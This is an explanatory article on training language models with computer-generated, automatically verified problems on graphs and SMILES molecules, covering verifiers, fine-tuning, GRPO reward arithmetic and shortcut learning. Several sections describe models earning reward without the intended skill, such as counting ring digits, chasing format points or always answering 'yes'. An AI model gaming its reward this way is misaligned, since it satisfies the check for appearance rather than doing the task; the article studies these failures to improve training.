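# Training language models on structured tasks with automatically checkable answers

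## Structured data, structural understanding and shortcuts

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, mostly from large collections of human writing. Developers usually train it further on narrower material, and one line of research uses problems generated by a computer program. The model might have to find the shortest route between two points in a small network of points and lines, or count the rings in a molecule taken from a database. Because software can work out the right answer, it can also mark the model's reply without a human judge. Such a problem is called a *checkable task*, and the program that marks the reply is a *verifier*.

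Being able to find shortest paths or count the rings in a molecule has almost no value in itself for a large language model (LLM). Textbook algorithms find shortest paths without error and with far less computation, and free chemistry software counts rings just as reliably. *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that "we don't need LLMs for shortest path". So the only good reason to train a model on such problems is that it might learn something else from them.

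Zhang and colleagues hope for gains on ordinary text with *hidden structure*, meaning relations that the text implies but does not list, such as the order of steps in a plan or the chain of facts that links a question to its answer. A gain on tasks or data unlike the training problems is called *transfer*. In chemistry, the hope rests on the principle that a molecule's structure determines its properties. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolecularIQ* that a model which cannot reliably find the rings in a molecule has no basis for reasoning about how those rings affect toxicity or reactivity. They know that software can answer their questions trivially, and they treat the questions as a minimum standard for a model that has learned molecular structure.

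Two training methods recur throughout this research. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes it more likely to produce those the verifier scores highly. Most of the experiments use models with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and results from them may not hold for larger models.

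### Graphs as text

A graph is a set of nodes together with the edges that join them. Edges may have directions, like one-way streets, or weights, like distances. A language model takes in only text, so somebody has to write the graph down, and the plainest way is an edge list, which names each edge by the two nodes at its ends:

(1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (1, 5), (4, 5)

This graph has five nodes. The shortest path from node 1 to node 4 runs through node 5 and uses two edges, while the route through nodes 2 and 3 uses three. The order of the pairs and the choice of numbers are arbitrary, so shuffling the list, or replacing the numbers with people's names and the edges with friendships, would not change the graph.

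Language models have not always treated such rewritings as equivalent. *Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) tested Google's PaLM 62B on the same graphs in nine different wordings. When asked for all the neighbours of a node, the model was right 19.8% of the time if the text listed the graph edge by edge, and 53.8% of the time if it gave each node's neighbours together. PaLM is now an old model, but the gap shows why the choice of format matters. *G1* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) noted that earlier work had found no format that was consistently best, and used the edge list.

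### Molecules as text

A molecule is also a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Chemists usually write it for computers in SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), a notation from the 1980s that puts the graph on one line. For example, toluene, a common solvent, has a ring of six carbon atoms with one more carbon attached, and two of its valid SMILES strings are `Cc1ccccc1` and `c1ccc(C)cc1`.

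SMILES strings can be read with a few rules, which the Daylight software manual sets out in its chapter *SMILES*. Each letter is an atom. A capital `C` is an ordinary carbon, and a lower-case `c` is a carbon in an aromatic ring, the especially stable kind found in benzene. Hydrogen atoms are mostly left out because the reader can infer them from the number of bonds each atom normally forms. Neighbouring letters share a bond. Round brackets enclose a branch, which is attached to the atom just before the opening bracket.

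A line of text can't loop back on itself, so to write a ring in SMILES, the writer cuts one of its bonds and puts the same digit after each of the two atoms that the bond had joined. In `Cc1ccccc1`, the two 1s mark a bond between the first and last lower-case carbons, which closes a ring of six. Once a ring has closed, the writer can reuse its digit for another ring, as Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* notes.

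Numbering the atoms of each string from left to right turns both into edge lists:

| SMILES | Carbon outside the ring | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| `Cc1ccccc1` | atom 1 | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (5, 6), (6, 7), (2, 7) |
| `c1ccc(C)cc1` | atom 5 | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), (4, 6), (6, 7), (1, 7) |

The lists differ only in how the atoms are numbered. The table also shows that bonded atoms can be far apart in a SMILES string, which makes the format awkward for a system that reads from left to right. In `Cc1ccccc1`, for example, atoms 2 and 7 are bonded but sit almost at opposite ends of the string. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025), in *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*, count this scattering of connected atoms among the main reasons language models misread molecules.

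A database that must store each molecule only once needs a single agreed string for it, so chemists have written algorithms that pick one of the many possible strings, called the *canonical SMILES*. For ethanol, Daylight's algorithm converts `OCC`, `C(O)C` and `C-C-O` to `CCO`. However, different programs, and even different settings of one program, can pick different canonical strings. Kikuchi, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation*, compared the strings in six public chemistry datasets with those that RDKit, a widely used open-source toolkit, produces for the same molecules. The two differed for 58.7% of about 22,800 records. A model that has learned one program's conventions will therefore quite often encounter molecules it knows written in unfamiliar ways.

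### Right answers from the wrong rule

Suppose a model's task is to count the six-membered rings in a molecule, and a verifier checks its answer. The model could simply count pairs of ring digits. Biphenyl, `c1ccccc1-c2ccccc2`, has two pairs and two six-membered rings, so the verifier marks the answer correct. Cyclopentylbenzene, `C1CCCC1c1ccccc1`, also has two pairs, but one of its rings has only five atoms, so the model would answer two when the correct answer is one.

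Counting digits is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers in training without using the structure the task is about, and that fails when conditions change. Jang and colleagues use this question in their training data, and their printed sample is a molecule with four six-membered rings whose string contains four pairs of ring digits. Finding rings and counting digits give the same answer on that item, so the verifier could not distinguish between them. Other questions have the same weakness. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) warns that a model can often spot an amide, a common chemical group, just by recognising the characters `C(=O)NC`, so success at naming groups can give a misleading picture of how well it reads molecules.

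The general idea of shortcut learning comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who grouped scattered failures of neural networks under that name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. One of their examples is a network that recognises cows on grass but fails when a cow appears on a beach, because it relied on the grass. In a toy experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned position and ignored shape.

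Their account distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly even on new examples of the same kind as its training data, so an ordinary test detects it, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut passes. At least three rules separated the stars from the moons (shape, position, and the number of white pixels), and nothing in the training pictures favoured the intended one. More data of the same kind would not have helped, which matters a good deal for problems that a program can generate without limit. If all the rings in the training molecules have six atoms, for example, digit-counting works as well on a million molecules as on a hundred.

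One advantage of generated problems over photographs is that the intended rule can be written down. Geirhos and colleagues observe that nobody can do this for most complex problems, but for rings and shortest paths, the software that computes the answers implements the rule. Researchers can therefore construct cases where a suspected shortcut must fail, such as cyclopentylbenzene. However, if the verifier checks only the final number, training doesn't favor the intended rule over the shortcut until it includes such cases.

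### Three signs of structural understanding

*Structural understanding* here means answering from the relations among the parts of the data. It has three signs that an experiment can test: the model still answers correctly when the notation changes, it can trace its answer to specific parts, and it also answers correctly on larger or unfamiliar cases.

A model should give the same answer about a molecule however the molecule is written, for example as `Cc1ccccc1` or `c1ccc(C)cc1`. Bartmann and colleagues reason that a model that works from structure should do equally well on canonical and non-canonical strings, and that a drop on non-canonical strings points to memorised patterns. In *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to graphs by describing them as numbered nodes, lettered nodes or circles of friends. Kikuchi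 and colleagues note, however, that consistency can come from a preparation step that rewrites every input in one standard form, in which case it reveals little about the model.

Tracing means naming the atoms, or listing the edges, that make the answer true. Bartmann and colleagues pair nearly every counting question with a second question that asks for the positions of the atoms involved in the same molecule. For cyclopentylbenzene, the correct answer is atoms 6 to 11. Counting digits alone does not give a model these positions. On a graph, the equivalent is to give the route as well as its length, so that a program can check every step against the edge list.

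Neither sign is enough without the other, as the ring question shows. The table compares digit-counting with a more selective shortcut, which counts only the pairs of digits that enclose a run of exactly six atoms in the string. It includes two spellings of decalin, a molecule with two six-membered rings that share a bond.

| Molecule | SMILES | Six-membered rings | Pairs of digits | Pairs enclosing six atoms |
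|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biphenyl | `c1ccccc1-c2ccccc2` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyclopentylbenzene | `C1CCCC1c1ccccc1` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Decalin | `C1CCCC2C1CCCC2` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decalin, respelled | `C1CC2CCCCC2CC1` | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Counting digits passes any test that checks only whether answers are consistent, because the number of digit pairs stays the same however a connected molecule is spelled as a single unbroken string. The rule gives the same wrong answer for cyclopentylbenzene every time, but asking for the atoms exposes it. The cleverer rule gets cyclopentylbenzene right and picks out the correct atoms in the first three rows. Respelling decalin exposes that rule, because the digits of one ring then enclose all ten atoms. Runcie and colleagues combine both tests by giving a model two random spellings of one molecule and asking which atom in the first corresponds to which atom in the second.

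The remaining sign of structural understanding is that the model still answers correctly on larger or unfamiliar cases. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2024 benchmark, train on graphs of 3 to 10 nodes and test on graphs of 11 to 25, and also do the reverse. Bartmann and colleagues sort molecules into three bands of complexity and draw their test molecules from families kept out of the training pool. Failure here is harder to interpret than failure under a change of notation, because even a chemist who understands rings can lose count in a big molecule. When Runcie and colleagues gave their atom-matching task to OpenAI's o3-mini, accuracy fell as the molecules grew but rose when the model reasoned for longer. The errors therefore seem to come at least partly from losing track of details, and not only from failing to understand structure.

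### Grounding is a separate question

When philosophers ask whether a language model understands, they are often asking about *grounding*, the connection between words and things in the world, rather than structural understanding. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces one influential doubt about grounding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. A model could show all three signs of structural understanding on toluene without having any link to the actual liquid. The reverse is also possible, since a painter may know toluene by its smell but be unable to read SMILES strings.

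*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses both questions mathematically. It examines what a learner could work out from text plus checked assertions, meaning reliable answers to whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Merrill and colleagues proved that if every expression keeps one value wherever it can validly appear, a finite number of these answers is enough to represent expressions in a way that preserves which ones mean the same thing. They also constructed a family of short programs whose output depends on a hidden number, possibly infinite, and proved that no finite number of answers is enough for these programs, because the hidden number could always be larger than the largest case the learner has checked. The proofs don't cover natural language, which they expect to be harder if anything,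 since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on a situation outside the text.

A verifier's marks are a kind of checked assertion. A complete SMILES string is close to the favourable case because, under fixed conventions, it represents the same molecular graph wherever it appears. This argument therefore does not rule out learning molecular structure from text and marks alone. It also does not show that training will succeed, because the learner in the proof for the favourable case searches through every possible string in order, and a neural network does not.

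## How a checkable problem becomes a training signal

In training on a checkable task, a program picks an object such as a graph or a molecule, generates a question about it and scores the model's reply. Training then adjusts the model based on that score. What the model can learn depends on the details of each step, especially on how the program scores replies.

### From an object to a question

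He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, build each task from three short functions: one draws random problems at a chosen difficulty, one writes a problem out as a question, and one checks replies. In one of their tasks, the model must find the cheapest path through a grid of numbers, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down. Their sample problem uses this grid:

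```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The checking function works out the lowest total for reaching each cell in turn. The total for the whole path is 24, which the function compares with the number in the model's reply. Raising the difficulty by one level adds a row and a column. The same few lines of code can produce and mark any number of these problems.

He and colleagues had a language model write the functions, and 418 tasks passed their quality checks. The answers still come from running code, which seems to matter. Training against the coded verifiers raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a general reasoning benchmark by 14% of its starting value, compared with 4% for training on solutions that a language model had written, with no code to check them.

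For graphs and molecules, researchers usually write the tasks by hand and use established software to compute the answers. To get realistic graphs, Guo and colleagues cut pieces of 5 to 35 nodes out of networks from a public repository. They chose each piece with a program that moved at random along the edges and occasionally jumped back to its starting point. They then used NetworkX, a standard graph library, to solve 50 kinds of problem on these pieces, and produced 2,000 training questions of each kind.

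Jang and colleagues took molecules from the public database ZINC250k and computed the answers with RDKit. Besides counting rings, the model has to say whether a molecule contains a given chemical group, measure its longest carbon chain outside the rings, rewrite its SMILES string in canonical form, and join two fragments into one molecule. Each question is a fixed sentence with blanks for the SMILES string and details such as the ring size.

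Difficulty is easy to set when a program creates the object. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 problem generators with adjustable settings, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Some settings change only the presentation, such as variable names, so the same problem can appear in different words. A molecule from a database has no such settings, so Jang and colleagues sorted molecules by a rough measure for each task, such as the number of rings for ring counting, and kept the middle of the range. The difficulty that works best depends on the starting model.

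### Four ways to score a reply

The verifier has to find the answer in the model's reply before scoring it, so the prompt includes an instruction to put the answer in a box or between set markers.

The simplest verifier checks for an exact match. Guo and colleagues use one for questions with a single correct value, such as the number of nodes. The right value earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The comparison is numerical, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer.

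When a question asks for a set, such as all the neighbours of a node, Guo and colleagues give partial credit. If A is the correct set and B is the model's set, the score is |A∩B|/|A∪B|, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. In one of their sample questions, the correct neighbours are nodes 3 and 10. A reply of 3 alone would score 1/2, and a reply of 3, 8 and 10 would score 2/3. Listing all ten nodes in the graph would score 2/10, so the model can't gain much by naming everything.

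Neither method works well when a problem has many correct solutions. In one of Guo and colleagues' samples, the task is to order six nodes so that every edge points forwards. The edges all run from node 1 to the other five, so all 120 orders that begin with node 1 are correct, but the printed answer gives only one. For such problems, Guo and colleagues use a program that tests whether the proposed solution meets the conditions. To check a route that should visit every node once, for example, the program confirms that each edge in the route exists and that no node is missing or repeated. For a shortest path, a program can check the edges and compare the path's length with the shortest possible length. As He and colleagues point out, checking a solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, can be much easier than finding one, so a verifier can sometimes mark problems for which nobody has prepared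 an answer.

These three methods give an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. A *process reward* also depends on the steps that lead to it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed both kinds of reward for deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected and for finding a shortest path. The model has to write its working in a set format so that a program can check each step against the graph.

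Under both designs, a reply earns 0.1 points for following the format and 1 point for a correct final answer. The process reward adds the average score of the steps. A correct step scores 0.05, a mistaken one 0, and one that mentions a node or edge missing from the graph −2. In shortest-path problems, a reply also loses 2 points under either design if its final answer includes an invented edge. These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives slightly larger format rewards of 0.2 for the whole reply and 0.1 for the working.

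### One problem under both rewards

Take a graph with six nodes, in which the third number for each edge is its length:

(1, 2, 4), (1, 3, 2), (2, 4, 5), (3, 4, 8), (3, 5, 3), (4, 6, 3), (5, 6, 6)

The shortest path from node 1 to node 6 is 1–3–5–6, with a length of 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The route 1–2–4–6 has a length of 12, and 1–3–4–6 has a length of 13.

Suppose the model writes four replies, all in the right format. In the first, it compares the routes correctly and answers 1–3–5–6. In the second, it gives the same answer, but in one of its four steps it rejects a route that uses a nonexistent edge between nodes 2 and 5. In the third, it overlooks the best route and answers 1–2–4–6, though everything in its working is true. In the fourth, it invents a short edge between nodes 3 and 6 in one of its four steps and answers 1–3–6.

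| Reply | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, correct working | 0.1 + 1 = 1.10 | 0.1 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.15 |
| Correct answer, invented edge in the working | 0.1 + 1 = 1.10 | 0.1 − 0.46 + 1 = 0.64 |
| Real route, but not the shortest | 0.1 + 0 = 0.10 | 0.1 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Invented edge in the working and the answer | 0.1 − 2 = −1.90 | 0.1 − 0.46 − 2 = −2.36 |

The −0.46 is the average score of three correct steps and one invented edge, (3 × 0.05 − 2)/4. Only the process reward gives different scores to the two replies with the correct answer. However, because the step scores are averaged, the penalty for an invented edge shrinks as the working gets longer. Replacing a correct step with an invented edge lowers the reward by 0.51 when there are four steps, but by only 0.05 when there are forty.

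### Learning from given answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs no verifier during training, only questions with replies to imitate. A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a question q and a target reply made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity that training reduces, called the *loss*, is

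loss = −[log P(y₁ | q) + log P(y₂ | q, y₁) + log P(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) + …]

Each term measures how low a probability the model assigns to the next target token, given the question and the earlier target tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) writes the same loss with a factor that is 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for tokens in the question, so the model learns to produce answers but not questions.

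The loss formula is the same whether the target is a bare answer or a worked solution, but the model learns different things from each. Guo and colleagues tried both. For a bare answer a, the loss is −log P(a | q). If a is the number of triangles in a graph, the target may be a single token, which doesn't show the model how to count. For a worked solution c followed by the answer, the loss is −log P(c, a | q) = −log P(c | q) − log P(a | q, c). Most of the target tokens are then in the working, and the model learns to write the answer after writing out the steps.

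Software such as NetworkX can easily produce answers, but not written explanations of them. Guo and colleagues therefore used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to generate eight solutions to each of 100 problems of each kind, and kept the solutions with correct final answers. This left about 4,500 worked examples, compared with nearly 100,000 answers without explanations. The filter checks only the final answer, so a solution with a false step can pass if its answer is right.

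SFT also penalizes other correct replies, because it trains the model to imitate a single target. In the ordering problem with 120 correct answers, training on the printed one makes the other 119 less likely. Training against a verifier avoids this because any correct order earns the point.

### Learning from scores

RLVR relies on the scores of the model's own replies. A single score is hard to use, because 1 point means little on an easy problem and a lot on a hard one. Many older methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and each reply's score r is compared with the scores of the whole group:

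A = (r − mean)/standard deviation

Training makes every token of a reply more likely when the reply's *advantage*, A, is positive, and less likely when A is negative.

Suppose two of eight replies are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct reply has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. In general, with k correct replies out of G, the advantages are √((G − k)/k) for a correct reply and −√(k/(G − k)) for a wrong one. The rarer a result is within the group, the larger its advantage is in absolute value.

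Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved what these advantages add up to. For each reply, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters that makes the reply more likely. The update from one question equals the average direction of the correct replies minus the average direction of the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. This multiplier is largest when half the replies are correct:

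| Correct replies out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong | 0 |

Their result describes the first update after the model has written its replies, and it leaves out two safeguards that GRPO normally includes. Guo and colleagues' version of the training objective has both. For each reply, the model tries to increase

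min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the reply's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The "clip" function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once a good reply's probability has risen by the fraction ε, raising it further doesn't increase the objective. KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those it made before training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that change. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001.

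Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much weight each question gets. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which squares the multiplier. A group with one correct reply out of eight has 66% as much weight as an evenly split group under GRPO, but 44% under Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. By their estimate, the division raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

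If the four path-finding replies form one GRPO group, the outcome reward gives both replies with the correct answer an advantage of +0.82. The process reward gives +0.93 to the one with correct working and +0.55 to the one with an invented edge. Training would still make the invented edge more likely, because the advantage applies to the whole reply and the correct answer outweighs the bad step. But if all eight replies in a group have the correct answer and only one contains the invented edge, the process reward gives that reply an advantage of −2.65, while the outcome reward gives all eight an advantage of 0. So this process reward is most useful once the model usually gets the answer right.

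### Small rewards and identical scores

GRPO compares scores only within a group, so their absolute size doesn't matter. Suppose all eight replies are wrong, but two follow the required format and earn 0.1 points for it. Those two again get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, as if the two had solved the problem. Even a tiny format reward can therefore dominate training while the model still fails at the task. This fits the GRPO runs of Stojanovski and colleagues, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the format. Scores jumped at the start as the model learned the format, then rose more slowly.

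He et al. multiply a score for the reply's format by a score for its answer, so a correctly formatted but wrong reply earns nothing. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves out format rewards on the grounds that they can discourage the model from exploring other ways to solve a problem.

If all the scores in a group are the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. When the only scores are right and wrong, and the model solves a problem with probability p, the replies in a group of G all get the same score with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight replies, this probability is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it succeeds only one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the average over the Big-Math problems at 44%.

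Larger groups help but require more computation. Using a simplified model with one adjustable parameter, Bay and Yearick calculated how many replies a group needs to produce 95% of the average update that an unlimited group would give. It needs 11 for a problem the model solves half the time and 69 for one it solves 5% of the time.

Another remedy is to discard any group with identical scores and draw another, which *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes large training systems doing. Its own method is meant to predict which questions will produce mixed scores, so that the model spends less time on the rest. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several more repairs, including one that uses the model's uncertainty at each token to assign advantages even when all scores are equal.

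Another option is to add a second reward. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows algebraically that this can restore differences within a group when every reply gets the same main reward. Process rewards and partial credit for sets can have the same effect. With partial credit, a reply that finds two of a node's three neighbours scores higher than one that finds none, even if no reply in the group is fully correct.

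Discarding groups doesn't help with a problem that the model never solves, since there is no correct reply to make more likely. On Guo and colleagues' hardest tasks, such as matching up the nodes of two graphs that have the same structure but different labels, the starting models often produced groups with only wrong replies. They therefore began with a short phase of SFT on the worked solutions. Even a small improvement helps. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 95% of groups of five, their usual size, contain only wrong replies. If SFT raises the success rate to 10%, that falls to 59%.

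### Where clear answers run out

An automatic score is only as objective as the question's definition of a right answer. Jang and colleagues chose their tasks because each has a single well-defined answer, but in chemistry that answer sometimes depends on the software. RDKit, for instance, offers several sets of rules for deciding whether a ring is aromatic. Furan, a ring of four carbons and one oxygen, is aromatic under the default set but not under the one called MDL. A model could understand furan's structure and still be marked wrong for counting aromatic rings under a different set of rules from the scorer's.

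Even the number of rings in a molecule can depend on how they are counted. Cubane has eight carbon atoms at the corners of a cube, so counting each square face as a ring gives six. One common definition counts only as many rings as are needed to build all the others, which gives five (12 bonds − 8 atoms + 1).

Canonical SMILES depends even more on convention. Jang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which ranks the atoms by properties such as their element and bonds, chooses a path through the molecule, and numbers the ring closures consistently. To match the expected string, a model must get the molecule's structure right and follow the canonicalization program's rules for breaking ties, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in either.

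A more tolerant verifier can't fix this task, because if it accepted any string that describes the right molecule, the model could score full marks by copying the question. When the task is to join two fragments, neither input is the answer, so a verifier could turn the reply back into a graph and accept any string that describes the right molecule.

A last difficulty arises when some answers are much more common than others. Suppose 90% of the questions in a yes-or-no task have the answer "yes". A model that always says "yes" averages 0.9 points per question without reading the molecule. GRPO with a simple right-or-wrong score gives it no signal to change, because its identical replies to each question all get the same score and every advantage is 0. SFT is less prone to getting stuck, because the model can still lower its loss by using any real clue about which molecules are exceptions.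 But giving "yes" a fixed probability of 90% instead of 50% already cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33.

High accuracy can hide this kind of guessing. Jang and colleagues tested two models, with and without their structural training, on ClinTox, a dataset about whether compounds fail clinical trials because they are toxic. Accuracy was 94.6% in all four cases. On a dataset about blocking HIV, the four scores ranged from 96.9% to 97.1%. One would expect such uniform scores if every model nearly always gave the more common answer, although the paper does not report how often the models gave each answer.

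Stojanovski and colleagues try to prevent lucky guesses by designing tasks with very many possible answers. For yes-or-no questions about generated graphs, a program can produce equal numbers of each answer. Researchers who use laboratory measurements of toxicity can't create additional toxic compounds on demand, so they can balance the answers only by repeating or discarding examples.

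## How a model can earn the right answer without the structure

Correct labels and balanced answers do not rule out shortcuts. The questions sometimes contain a clue, such as a simple count that tends to go with one answer, and the verifier sometimes gives full marks to a reply that avoids the question.

### Clues in correctly labelled questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, generated small logic puzzles about a person called Alice. A short one might read:

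Alice is smart. Alice is cautious. If Alice is smart and cautious, she is sad. If she is sad, she is evil. Is Alice evil?

The answer is yes, and takes two steps to reach. The real puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives, up to 120 rules and at most six steps. The meanings of the adjectives don't affect the answers.

The model was BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It read each puzzle and answered true or false without writing out any steps. Before training it, Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that BERT can solve these puzzles. They set its parameters by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, and this version got every puzzle right. So if a trained BERT failed, the cause would be what it had learned, not a lack of capacity.

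Two methods generated the training puzzles. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The answer-first method decides at random which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any puzzle of the allowed size, and both label every puzzle correctly. Each supplied 560,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new puzzles.

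| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answer-first, slightly altered | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

The paradox in the title is that the model was almost perfect on the kind of puzzle it had trained on, but sometimes little better than chance on the harder puzzles from another generator, although the rules of logic were the same. Training on both kinds didn't solve the problem. Accuracy fell again when the researchers changed the answer-first method to give each true statement more alternative proofs.

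One clue the model used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is "true" more often in puzzles with more rules. Among the rule-first puzzles, answers were evenly split at 38 rules, but 92.7% were "true" at 80 rules. This pattern will appear in almost any collection of such puzzles, even when every label is correct.

To check that the model relied on this clue, Zhang, Li and colleagues built a rule-first dataset in which true and false were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original data scored 88.3% on the new dataset's six-step puzzles, down from 95.5%. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step answer-first puzzles, up from 57.3%, so removing this one clue helped but left most of the gap.

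Removing every clue by balancing true and false puzzles would require generating far too many puzzles. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature are true, and p is more than half, keeping equal numbers of true and false puzzles leaves only a fraction 2(1 − p) of them. The generator must therefore produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles to fill a dataset of the same size. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so it would need about 5.5 times as many. Among those that also had a certain average rule length, 97.5% were true, and the factor was 20. When the number of rules was also fixed at 58, 99.1% were true, and the factor was 56.

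BERT is a small, old model, and it had to answer without working through the steps, so these accuracies are weak evidence of how a current model that writes out its reasoning would do. But the clue doesn't depend on the model, and graph problems contain the same kind of clue. Adding an edge to a graph can never disconnect two nodes, so in randomly generated graphs, a model could often use the number of edges to guess whether two nodes are connected.

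### Copying the path and guessing the first step

A model can also use earlier parts of the correct answer as a shortcut to later parts. In SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called *teacher forcing*. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a problem in which those earlier tokens reveal most of the answer.

Their "path-star" graph has a start node with several separate arms. The model gets a shuffled edge list, the start and the end of one arm, and must write the path between them. Here is a small example with two arms, in which the model has to get from node 7 to node 8:

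(5, 1), (7, 2), (9, 4), (1, 8), (7, 5), (2, 9)

One arm runs 7–2–9–4 and the other 7–5–1–8, so the target is 7, 5, 1, 8. Since the prompt names the start node, training has three nodes left to teach:

| Node to predict | Correct nodes already shown | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Work out which arm ends at 8 |
| 1 | 7, 5 | Find the edge that starts at 5 and copy its other end |
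| 8 | 7, 5, 1 | Find the edge that starts at 1 and copy its other end |

Only the first prediction requires planning. A model that copies perfectly but picks the first node at random has a loss of 0.69 on this target, all of it from the first node. With longer arms, a larger share of the tokens would require only copying.

An easy way to find the first node is to work backwards. The only edge into 8 comes from 1, and the only edge into 1 comes from 5. But once the model has learned to copy, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn this method. The only remaining feedback is whether the first node was right, and the model gets that node right reliably only if every backward step is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that, under certain assumptions, the search for the right combination of steps then takes exponentially long. For example, with ten candidate operations for each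 of five steps, there would be 10⁵ combinations to try.

They trained several models on 200,000 of these graphs, including GPT-2 Large, which had already learned from ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Training continued until the models reproduced the training paths perfectly, so they must have memorised the first steps. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing, roughly half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. Generating more graphs would not remove the problem, because copying works on all of them.

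Further tests supported this explanation. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm of the graph to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When models had to write the path in reverse from the goal, even those without any earlier training learned the task, because copying then gives the right answer at every step. The researchers also trained models with the correct nodes hidden behind a placeholder. Most could not learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new examples, getting the last nodes right before the earlier ones.

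Later papers mostly discuss what causes the failure. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that hiding the nodes did not work consistently, but treats its occasional success as further evidence against teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points to an additional mismatch between training, where the model always continues from correct nodes, and use, where it continues from its own guesses. One bad guess therefore spoils everything after it.

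The result does not rule out teaching planning through next-token training. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is compatible with earlier proofs that worked steps make hard problems learnable, because their training target contains no worked steps before the first node. If the model first wrote "8 comes from 1, 1 comes from 5, 5 comes from 7", it could get the right answer by copying from those steps. The order of the text in training data therefore matters, because with a bare path the model has to choose the first node before writing any of the reasoning behind that choice.

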